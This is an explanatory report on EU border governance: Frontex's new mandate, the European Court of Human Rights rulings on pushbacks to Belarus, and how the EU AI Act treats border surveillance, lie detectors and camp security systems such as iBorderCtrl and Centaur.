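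The Commission's announcement refers to attempts to weaponise migration but includes no separate task of countering drones. The current regulation's definition of air border surveillance already covers unmanned aircraft flights across the external border, so Frontex can argue that it may watch for drones. Stopping them raises a further problem, because an officer who jams or shoots down a drone cannot always tell whether it belongs to a smuggler or to the Russian armed forces.

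Dönmez (2026), in *BE-ja forcon sigurinë në kufijtë lindorë me forcë të reagimit të shpejtë*, reports that Brunner announced a large drone exercise in the Baltic region when he spoke in the European Parliament on 24 November, and said that more than 600 Frontex officers were working between Finland and Bulgaria. Poland alone has many times that number of soldiers on its border with Belarus. In 2021 it chose not to ask Frontex for patrols there, although the agency has its headquarters in Warsaw. The new force would deploy only at a government's request, so by not making one Poland could keep Frontex's human rights monitors away from the places where the allegations are most serious.

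In November 2025, Frontex halted an operation to return Pakistanis from Poland after a campaign group warned that they might be in danger if returned, according to ECRE. Article 46 of the Frontex regulation sets out when the agency should suspend or end its activities, including over violations of fundamental rights. Many governments want to revisit that article, which could weaken one of the few outside checks on their conduct.

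Protect Not Surveil, a coalition that campaigns to defund Frontex, predicts in *EU transforms Frontex into a high-tech deportation command centre* (2026) that the proposal will send billions to surveillance, security and defence contractors. Frontex's new purchasing role would probably bring them more business, but the budget must also pay for thousands of staff and for deportations, so "billions" is a guess. As of early December 2026, the European Parliament and member states had yet to negotiate a final text.

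### What the Strasbourg court decided

On the day Brunner spoke, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on pushbacks to Belarus that took place in 2021 and 2022. The Grand Chamber, the court's largest panel of judges, heard three cases, brought by Afghans against Poland, Iraqi Kurds against Latvia, and Cubans against Lithuania. The applicants' main complaint fell under Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, as well as sending anyone to a country where they face a real risk of such treatment.

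Under the court's earlier rulings, a state that had not examined a person's asylum claim could return them to a country they had passed through only after checking that they could get a proper asylum procedure there. This requirement is meant to prevent a chain of removals in which, for example, Poland returns an Afghan to Belarus and Belarus returns him to the Taliban.

The Grand Chamber dropped that check for instrumentalised migration. The press release, the European Court of Human Rights' *Responding to realities of instrumentalisation of migration at Belarus border* (2026), explains that asking whether Belarus has an adequate asylum procedure "lacked pertinence", given what Belarus was trying to do. Instead, before removing anyone, officials must detect two kinds of people:

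- those with evident vulnerabilities, for example because of age, illness or disability
- those with a specific basis for claiming that return would evidently expose them to an immediate risk of death or serious ill-treatment

People who claim to face a specific danger must produce the evidence that could reasonably be expected in their circumstances. The judges promised to consider how hard it is to gather evidence in those circumstances.

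| Country | Ruling on removal to Belarus | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | Violation for the first applicant | Unanimous |
| Latvia | Violation for the children and the relatives with them, but not for the other adults | Unanimous |
| Lithuania | No violation | 11 to 6 |

The court also examined complaints about living conditions, detention, legal remedies and the right to bring a case. Notes from Poland reports violations by all three countries, so Lithuania's must concern one of these complaints. The three states have to pay €182,500 in total, according to Pozirk's *European court orders Poland, Latvia and Lithuania to compensate migrants over pushbacks* (2026).

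Poland's deputy minister for migration called the rulings a victory. Rath (2026), in *Urteil zu Pushbacks*, a report in the left-wing German newspaper taz, also presented them as a win for Poland, under a headline about fewer rights for refugees. Its summary says that Poland acted correctly, but omits the unanimous ruling in favour of the first Afghan applicant. Still, both are right that the rulings moved the law in governments' favour. The court had already moved that way in 2020, when it accepted Spain's immediate return of two men who had climbed the fence at Melilla. Kamiński (2026), in *Awaiting the European Court of Human Rights’ Judgment on Pushbacks*, had noted that in that case the Grand Chamber departed from the smaller panel that heard it first.

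The Afghan won because the Strasbourg court had an emergency order in force in his case when Poland removed him on 20 October 2021, and the judges held that this put him among the people with a specific claim of danger. People can ask the court for such an order themselves, but someone stranded in a forest is unlikely to manage it without outside help. Without an order, an Afghan with the same history would have had to convince a border guard that he was in danger.

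### Does hostile pressure change the law?

Governments argue that ordinary asylum law was written for people who flee on their own account, and that a hostile state can use it as a weapon. If each person who crosses is entitled to months of accommodation, interviews and appeals, Belarus can impose that cost on Poland as often as it likes for the price of a flight and a bus ride. Belarus might also hide saboteurs among the migrants, a risk Frontex mentions in its analysis for 2025 and 2026.

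The argument about cost is sound but easy to overstate. Poland took in around a million Ukrainians after February 2022, far more people than have ever come through the forest from Belarus. The government can reply that it chose to admit the Ukrainians, whereas Belarus controls how fast people arrive at this border. That justifies faster procedures and pressure on Belarus and the airlines, which worked in 2021, but it doesn't justify pushing people back without checking who would be in danger. The risk of saboteurs is also a reason to check, because an officer who pushes a man back after two minutes learns nothing about him, and the man can try again the next night.

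Amnesty International (2025) warned before the hearing against attempts to "normalize discriminatory exemptions from human rights" in the name of emergencies. Opponents of pushbacks also argue that the ban on returning people to danger has no exceptions. This is true of Article 3 of the Convention, but the 1951 Refugee Convention makes an exception for a refugee who is a danger to the country's security. Officials can apply that exception only to an individual whose case they have examined, so it cannot justify turning back a group.

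The Grand Chamber reduced what officials must do to find out whether the ban applies, without creating an exception to the ban itself. In practice, this can have much the same effect as an exception. The 32 Afghans say that Belarus eventually sent them back to Afghanistan, where they now live. The abandoned check was meant to prevent such returns. Under the new test, officials look mainly for people who are visibly vulnerable or can point to a specific, immediate danger. A healthy young man who fears the Taliban but faces no specific threat in Belarus could easily fail it.

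The rulings also did not decide whether Poland's 2025 suspension of asylum claims is lawful, since the removals took place years earlier and EU law sets separate limits. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that Lithuania could not stop people who had entered illegally from applying for asylum, even during an emergency caused by arrivals from Belarus. The 2024 crisis regulation gives states facing instrumentalisation more time to register applications and lets them decide more cases at the border, but it does not let them refuse to accept applications. Poland relies on treaty articles that leave national security and public order to member states, but the Court of Justice has refused to read these as a general permission to set EU law aside.

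Using the crisis procedure would give Poland much of what it wants. It could hold people near the border, interview them quickly and send those with no valid claim to protection back to their home countries, if those countries would take them. This would cost more than a pushback, and some people would wait in closed centres for weeks. If Poland continues with summary returns, it will at least have to show that its officers look for the people whom the Strasbourg court told them to detect. The fence already has cameras, so Poland could keep the footage of each removal, give it to an independent inspector, and publish how many people officers did not return because they were children, ill or in specific danger.

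## The EU AI Act's migration rules and its national security exemption

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It came into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, sets strict conditions for uses it classes as high-risk, and leaves most others largely alone. The high-risk uses include several kinds of border system, so software that finds people in the forest between Poland and Belarus could be covered. But the Act excludes systems used only for defence or national security, and Poland describes much of its border work as defence or national security.

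### The four high-risk categories

Annex III of the Act lists four kinds of migration and border system as high-risk. The examples in the table come from the European Commission's guidance page *Migration, asylum and border control management*.

| Category | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Polygraphs and similar tools | Software that rates a traveller's credibility in an interview | Software that only transcribes the interview |
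| Assessing the risk a person poses | A score used to choose travellers for a second inspection | A forecast of arrivals in which nobody is identifiable |
| Helping to examine asylum, visa or residence applications | Software that judges whether an applicant's story is plausible | A chatbot that directs applicants to the right form |
| Detecting, recognising or identifying people | A tower or drone that alerts a patrol to people near the border | A system used only to find people in distress at sea |

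In May, the European Commission was still consulting on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Such guidelines are not binding, and the courts will decide disputed cases.

The Act covers only software that infers how to produce its output, so simple screening rules, such as a fixed list of if-then conditions, may not count as AI. But if AI finds patterns in old overstay records and a simple program then applies them to named travellers, the European Commission considers the two together high-risk. ETIAS could therefore be covered even if its screening rules are simple, provided that Frontex uses AI to find the patterns on which they are based.

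Other distinctions would make little difference to a traveller. Software that flags a car because its journey took unusually long is high-risk if the alert is about the driver, but not if it only sends the car to a technical inspection, even when guards then routinely check the passengers. A forecast that 500 people will reach a stretch of border next week is not high-risk either, although a government could use it to post guards there and turn them all back. Recital 60, part of the Act's introduction, says states should not use border AI to get round the Refugee Convention or to return people to danger. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital creates no duty by itself.

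The Act bans software that infers emotions at work and in schools, but not at borders. However, Annex III covers border systems only "in so far as their use is permitted" by other laws, so classifying a lie detector as high-risk does not authorize a government to use it.

### What providers and authorities must do

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must manage the system's risks, document how accurate it is for particular groups of people, and design it so that a person can oversee and overrule it. For most border systems, the provider checks its own compliance and needs no outside approval.

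An authority that uses a high-risk system must:

- follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to trained staff who have the power to overrule the system
- assess its likely effect on fundamental rights before first using it
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise
- suspend it if there is reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights
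- refuse to use it if the provider has not registered it
- inform people when it makes, or helps to make, decisions about them

Most of these duties are in *Article 26*, which the European Commission publishes in its official online text of the Act. *Article 86*, from the same source, gives people seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This could help the technician from Detroit whose ETIAS application Portugal refused, as she might learn that a screening rule had counted against her. But other EU or national laws can restrict this right, and ETIAS's rules are secret.

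Authorities face much weaker penalties than companies. A company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined. EU agencies such as Frontex can be fined at most €750,000, about 0.04% of the annual budget the Commission has proposed for Frontex from 2028.

### A register the public cannot read

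Providers and public authorities must register most high-risk systems in an EU database. Most of it is public, but entries on migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section. According to the European Commission's *Article 49*, only the Commission and the national supervisors responsible for these systems, usually data protection authorities, can access that section.

Even those supervisors see less in the restricted entries than the public can read about, for example, a system for sorting job applications. The restricted entries leave out the description of how a system works and what data it uses, the instructions for use, and the summaries of the authority's impact assessments. A supervisor can still ask an authority for these documents, and the register shows which authority to ask, but a lawyer or journalist cannot see even a system's name.

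Verfassungsblog's *Regulating AI at Europe's Borders* (2024) argues that the AI Act's exceptions for migration will create gaps in accountability. The register is the clearest example, because the Act withholds the whole entry, not just the parts that would help someone avoid a check. Hiding where a drone patrols makes sense, but it is less clear how a smuggler would benefit from knowing that a ministry owns a tool for checking asylum seekers' accents.

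### One pair of eyes or two

Article 14 of the EU AI Act normally bars anyone from acting on a match from facial recognition that searches for people at a distance until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

If a reviewer wrongly confirms one in ten false matches, ten of every 100 innocent people falsely matched will face action. Requiring a second reviewer, equally careful and fully independent, to confirm each match would reduce that to one. A small border post may have only one officer on duty at night, but a government could let a colleague review the pictures remotely.

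The exception applies only where a law provides for it, and the ordinary duty of human oversight remains. Officers must be able to disregard the match, and the provider must design the system so that officers stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

### Deadlines that moved in 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for border systems and the other uses in Annex III. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisors. The bans have applied since February 2025. The register and the right to an explanation are not in the postponed chapters, but both depend on a system being high-risk, so they will probably have little effect before December 2027.

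Systems already in use have longer to comply. The table follows *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act.

| System | First in service | Must comply by |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the large EU border and police databases | Before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
| AI in the same databases | 2 August to 1 December 2027 | Apparently 2 August 2030 |
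| Another system meant for public authorities | Before 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| Any of these | From 2 December 2027 | Immediately |

The databases include the Schengen Information System, the Entry/Exit System and ETIAS. The second row exists because the amendment moved the general date but did not change the databases' date of 2 August 2027. If ETIAS misses that date and starts in October 2027, the general rule for public authorities seems to apply, and ETIAS has only five months less to comply. If it starts in January 2028, any high-risk AI in it must comply from the first day. Officials who want to avoid that have a reason to launch before December 2027, whether or not the Entry/Exit System's records are reliable by then.

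Some transition period is reasonable because old databases are hard to rebuild, and changing one can disrupt the others that exchange data with it. But four years after the original date is a long time for systems that affect millions of people, and some of the duties, such as training reviewers properly, require no rebuilding.

### A defence drone that finds migrants

Article 2(3) excludes AI from the Act insofar as it is sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, regardless of who operates it, so it covers a drone that a private contractor flies over a battlefield but not one that a soldier flies to help border guards catch migrants.

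An EU country's army might buy drones in 2026 to look for enemy reconnaissance teams, using software that picks out people in the forest. In 2028 the army might begin to send border guards the location of anyone it finds crossing illegally.

| Use of the drone | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Only to find enemy soldiers | No |
| To find enemy soldiers and alert border guards to migrants | Yes, to the border work, as a high-risk use |
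| To find everyone who crosses, because the government calls all illegal crossings a threat to national security | Disputed |

The Act's introduction explains that the law covers a system built for defence when someone uses it, even temporarily, for law enforcement or public security. The manufacturer sold the drone for defence, so it had no duties under the Act. The authority that repurposed the drone would probably have to take on the provider's duties, including documenting training data that it may never have seen. The authority would need the manufacturer's help, and should ask for that in the original contract.

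Since the border work began after 2 December 2027, the duties should apply at once. The government might argue that the drone entered service in 2026 and so has until August 2030, but that argument is weak because the Act defines entry into service by a system's intended purpose, which in 2026 was defence. It would be stronger if the army had used one of these drones at the border before December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the 2026 law clarified who benefits from the grace period, and later drones of the same type could probably share it.

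The government first decides whether the exclusion applies. If it considers the drone exempt, it will not register the drone, and the supervisor may never learn of it. A supervisor who finds out can challenge the decision, and a national court can refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice. That court's earlier refusal to let governments set EU law aside on security grounds would count against the exemption, and so would the word "exclusively" if the drone sends its feed to a border guard's screen every night. The EU could make the exclusion easier to check by requiring authorities that rely on it for a system near the border to notify the supervisor in confidence.

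A man the drone finds in the forest would learn very little, even if the Act applies. The guards should tell him about the system if it helped them make a decision about him, but they could argue that it only told them where to look. They could also argue that he has no right to an explanation, because they would return him for crossing illegally, not because of the drone's alert. He cannot search the register. He could ask for any footage of himself under data protection law, but that law also has an exception for national security. If the guards push him back within minutes, he is unlikely to exercise any of these rights.

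### iBorderCtrl, the automated lie detector

Europe has already tried one of the tools that Annex III now lists. iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project costing €4.5 million, ran trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. *AI Lie Detector?* (Meyer, 2018) describes a two-stage process. Travellers first uploaded a passport, a visa and proof of funds at home, then answered questions from a computer-generated border guard. At the border, officers were to briefly check people the software rated low-risk and examine the others more closely. *AI Border Guards are Being Tested at the Edge of Fortress Europe* (Warin, 2019) reports that the trials lasted nine months and that participation was voluntary.

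The lie detector calculated a "deception risk" from facial movements and other non-verbal behaviour, as its developers explain in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018). In an earlier test on 32 people, it was about 75% accurate. The researchers acknowledged that the group was unbalanced, according to The Intercept (2019). The group was also so small that chance could have shifted the result considerably. If the software judged 24 of the 32 people correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 87%.

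Even if the software were reliably 75% accurate, it would be poor for screening. If 100 of 10,000 travellers lied, it would flag 75 liars and 2,475 honest people, so about 97% of the people it flagged would be honest.

A reporter from The Intercept tried the system at the border between Serbia and Hungary and answered honestly. The software judged four of her 16 answers to be lies, which she learned only by formally requesting her personal data. A system that judged each answer correctly 75% of the time would be expected to make four errors in 16. If its errors were independent, only about one honest traveller in 100 would get through 16 questions without a false accusation.

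The underlying idea is also doubtful. MIT Technology Review describes the psychological research behind such software as even flimsier than that behind the polygraph. An officer has no good way to check a high deception score by looking at the traveller's face, so human review would do little to correct a wrong score.

### The fight over the project's documents

Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, asked for the documents on iBorderCtrl's legality and ethics. According to *EU*, an account of the case by the free-speech group ARTICLE 19, the EU's research agency gave him one document in full and part of another. It withheld the rest to protect the companies involved.

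Patrick Breyer sued in March 2019. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ordered the release of passages on the reliability, ethics and legality of such technology in general, but not those about iBorderCtrl itself. Breyer said that the assessment of the tool's legality, its rate of false positives and the risk of discrimination stayed secret. The Court of Justice dismissed his appeal on 7 September 2023. Biometric Update's *EU court rules research can be trade secret* reports that the judges put the companies' commercial interests ahead of the public's interest in the information.

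A company can fairly keep its source code from competitors, but that does not justify withholding error rates, which do not reveal a tool's design, especially when taxpayers paid for the work. One traveller obtained her own result under data protection law, but the law on access to documents did not give the public the figures needed to judge whether anyone should use the tool.

The AI Act excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, so a similar trial with travellers would probably be covered. The provider would have to record the system's accuracy, and a supervisory authority could read the figures, but the public would still depend on the same access-to-documents law that Breyer used without success.

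### Centaur and Hyperion in the Greek camps

Greece used automated surveillance on asylum seekers who could not opt out. From 2021 it opened new fenced camps for them on the Aegean islands, with EU money. The camps' security system, Centaur, sends pictures from cameras and drones to a control room at the migration ministry in Athens, and includes software meant to detect unusual behaviour. Another system, Hyperion, controls the gates, where residents present a card and a fingerprint to enter or leave.

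In February 2022, Greek rights groups and an academic complained to the country's data protection authority. In April 2024, the authority fined the ministry €175,000, the largest penalty it had imposed on a public body. The ministry's assessments of how the systems affected privacy were incomplete, and it had not cooperated properly with the investigation. The authority gave the ministry three months to comply with the law but did not order it to switch off either system.

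This was an achievement for ordinary data protection law, which needed no special rules on AI, but it took 26 months, during which residents had to keep using the gates. The fine moved money from one part of the Greek state to another. The order was more valuable, because a proper assessment would have to explain why each system was necessary and how long it kept people's data. But a ministry can correct its paperwork without changing anything residents would notice.

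Parts of Centaur would probably be high-risk under the AI Act. The European Commission classes software as high-risk if it tracks identified people in a reception centre and alerts staff, but not if it only detects a crowd surge or a loud disturbance. Hyperion's classification is less certain, because confirming that a fingerprint belongs to the cardholder is different from searching for an unknown person's identity.

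Data protection law already required the ministry to carry out an assessment in 2021, so the Act's duty to assess a system before using it would not have been new. The register would have helped more, because the authority could have seen the systems listed there and asked for the assessments without waiting for a complaint. However, the groups that complained could not have used the register, so the next such system may be harder for them to discover.

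### Bans, secrecy and flexibility

During the negotiations on the Act, a coalition of rights groups asked for bans on lie detectors at borders, on automated risk assessments of individual migrants, and on forecasts used to stop people from reaching safety. They argued that relying on testing and human oversight means assuming a tool can be made acceptable, and that people at a border cannot easily refuse the tool or complain about it.

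iBorderCtrl supports a ban on lie detectors. The Act demands an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no minimum, and careful documentation does not make a face reveal a lie. Governments can answer that the trial ended without a general roll-out, so ordinary testing was enough. The public cannot check whether poor results were the reason. The project also had successors: AlgorithmWatch found that another EU project, TRESSPASS, used its results and concepts for land borders.

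The Greek case is weaker support for a ban. A camera that detects a fire or a fight in a crowded camp can save lives, and the harm depends on whether the software also tracks individuals and who can see the images. A narrower rule could allow fire alarms and forbid continuous tracking of residents. Enforcing the existing rules before the camps opened was more urgent. EDRi's *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments* quotes the migration lawyer Petra Molnar asking for "stricter governance mechanisms", which fits both episodes better than a ban on all border AI.

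Governments want secrecy because smugglers could adapt to systems they understood, and because companies might not bid for work if rivals could read their designs. The concern about smugglers does not explain why information about iBorderCtrl was withheld, which the courts justified on commercial grounds, or why the ministry cooperated poorly with a regulator that was bound to keep the ministry's secrets.

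The case for flexibility is that conditions at a border can change faster than a ministry can complete an assessment, as they did in Poland in 2021, when thousands of people arrived within months. The Greek government had planned its camps in advance, so an emergency doesn't explain why its assessments were incomplete. A short emergency period, after which the authority had to finish its assessment or stop using the system, would let governments respond to sudden arrivals without excusing incomplete assessments for projects planned in advance.
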